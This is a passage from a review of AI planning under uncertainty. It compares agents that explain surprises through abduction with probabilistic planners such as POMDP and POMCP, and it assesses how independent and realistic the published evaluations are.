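A probabilistic model can hide a missing event more easily. Suppose the rover's designer models wheel slip but not pits. A rover stuck in a pit can then attribute every failure to slip and keep trying. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about one in ten million under this model, so the designer could have the agent treat very improbable observations as a sign that the model is wrong. The basic belief update does not do this, because dividing by P(o | b, a) discards the information about how improbable the observation was.

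Sampling has a related weakness. If no particle fits a new observation, the agent has no belief left to update and must find states that fit, which is the task abduction addresses.

Readable explanations also help people decide whether to trust a system. Yuan and colleagues recall that early medical programs such as MYCIN diagnosed at least as accurately as specialists, but doctors were reluctant to use them, largely because the programs could not explain their advice clearly. This is a reason for an agent to be able to explain itself when asked, but it doesn't require the agent to plan from that explanation. An agent could choose its actions using the whole belief and give people the most relevant explanation.

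### Joining causes and probabilities

Some recent work tries to combine the two approaches. *A Translation of Probabilistic Event Calculus into Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, D'Asaro and Dickens, 2025) starts from a version of the event calculus in which actions can have several outcomes, each with its own probability. That logic can be used to calculate how likely a fact is to hold at a later time, but it has no method for choosing actions to reach a goal. The paper translates it into a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent always knows the current state. The designer can then add rewards and use existing learning methods to find a policy, which specifies what to do in each state.

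Xu and colleagues can then translate the policy back into the event calculus as readable rules, each giving the action the agent performs at a certain time if certain facts hold. With ten true-or-false facts and 20 points in time, there could be 20,480 rules even if the agent takes only one action at a time. They remove the rules for states the agent will never reach and shorten the conditions of the rest. They demonstrate the method on a small logistics problem and leave a formal analysis of its efficiency to future work.

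The method makes the agent's plan readable but does not explain surprises. Its conditional queries calculate the probability of a later fact given an earlier one. Explaining why a rover failed to move requires reasoning backward to what must already have been true.

Cannizzaro (2025), in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, brings explicit causes into POMDP planning. Among other problems, he addresses confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both an action and its result. Suppose a rover learns from past drives in which human operators drove slowly whenever the ground looked soft. Slow drives will have ended in sand more often, so the rover may conclude that driving slowly makes it sink. Cannizzaro extends planning during execution to account for such hidden factors.

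His thesis also develops ways for robots to explain what happened after a task, using counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. It describes the standard procedure, which begins with abduction: the agent infers the hidden conditions from what happened. The agent then changes the action in its model and predicts the new outcome under the same conditions. For example, to judge whether digging first would have freed a stuck rover, the agent starts by inferring how probable a pit was. Because abduction here produces probabilities for the hidden conditions instead of one chosen history, the agent can reason backwards and stay uncertain.

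Dodampegama and Sridharan (2026) combine logic with learned predictions rather than with probabilistic planning. Their agent works alongside a person in a simulated home, using an answer-set program and predictions of what the person will do next. It can also explain its own decisions and the person's when asked. This design keeps the readability of the explicit approach, but the work does not test whether explaining surprises leads to better actions than replanning.

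### How far to trust the comparisons

The evidence that explanation beats replanning comes mainly from a small group of researchers. Molineaux and Klenk co-wrote both papers on ARTUE's tests and the DHAgent paper, and Molineaux also worked on FoolMeTwice and the goal monitors. The results may still be right, but people who understand a method well tend to choose problems it can solve. An independent group might have chosen other domains or a stronger replanner.

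Independent replication would also have been difficult because, according to Paredes and Ruml, the Navy simulation used to test ARTUE was proprietary. They built Harvester World to capture the essential features of the original scenarios. Their results challenge the interpretation of ARTUE's success, but they did not check the original figures. Each group has therefore tested its own agent in its own environment against competitors it chose.

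All these comparisons took place in simulation. *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat*, by Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues, is later work from the same institutions that uses a more realistic simulator, in which aircraft fire radar-guided missiles with a range of about 50 kilometres. But even a detailed simulator contains only the events that somebody programmed. In the 2012 experiment, the agent knew every kind of event in the simulation, which avoided model errors. A robot outdoors will meet events that its model lacks, and an agent that trusts its explanations could then do worse than one that simply replans.

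The comparisons also provide little evidence about time. Molineaux and colleagues reported the goals that DHAgent achieved but not how long it took, and McKenney and Ruml gave their planner unlimited planning time. The 2015 patrol experiment provides the closest evidence, but it compared DiscoverHistory with a simple forward search, not a probabilistic planner.

The 2012 rover domain would suit a direct comparison between explanation and probabilistic planning. Its hazards have known probabilities, and everything after the starting state is deterministic, so a planner could sample starting states and simulate each one forwards. McKenney and Ruml mention a suitable method, POMCP (2010), which represents its belief as a sample of possible states. Running POMCP and DHAgent with the same time limit and the same model errors would show how much performance an agent loses by committing to a single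 explanation.
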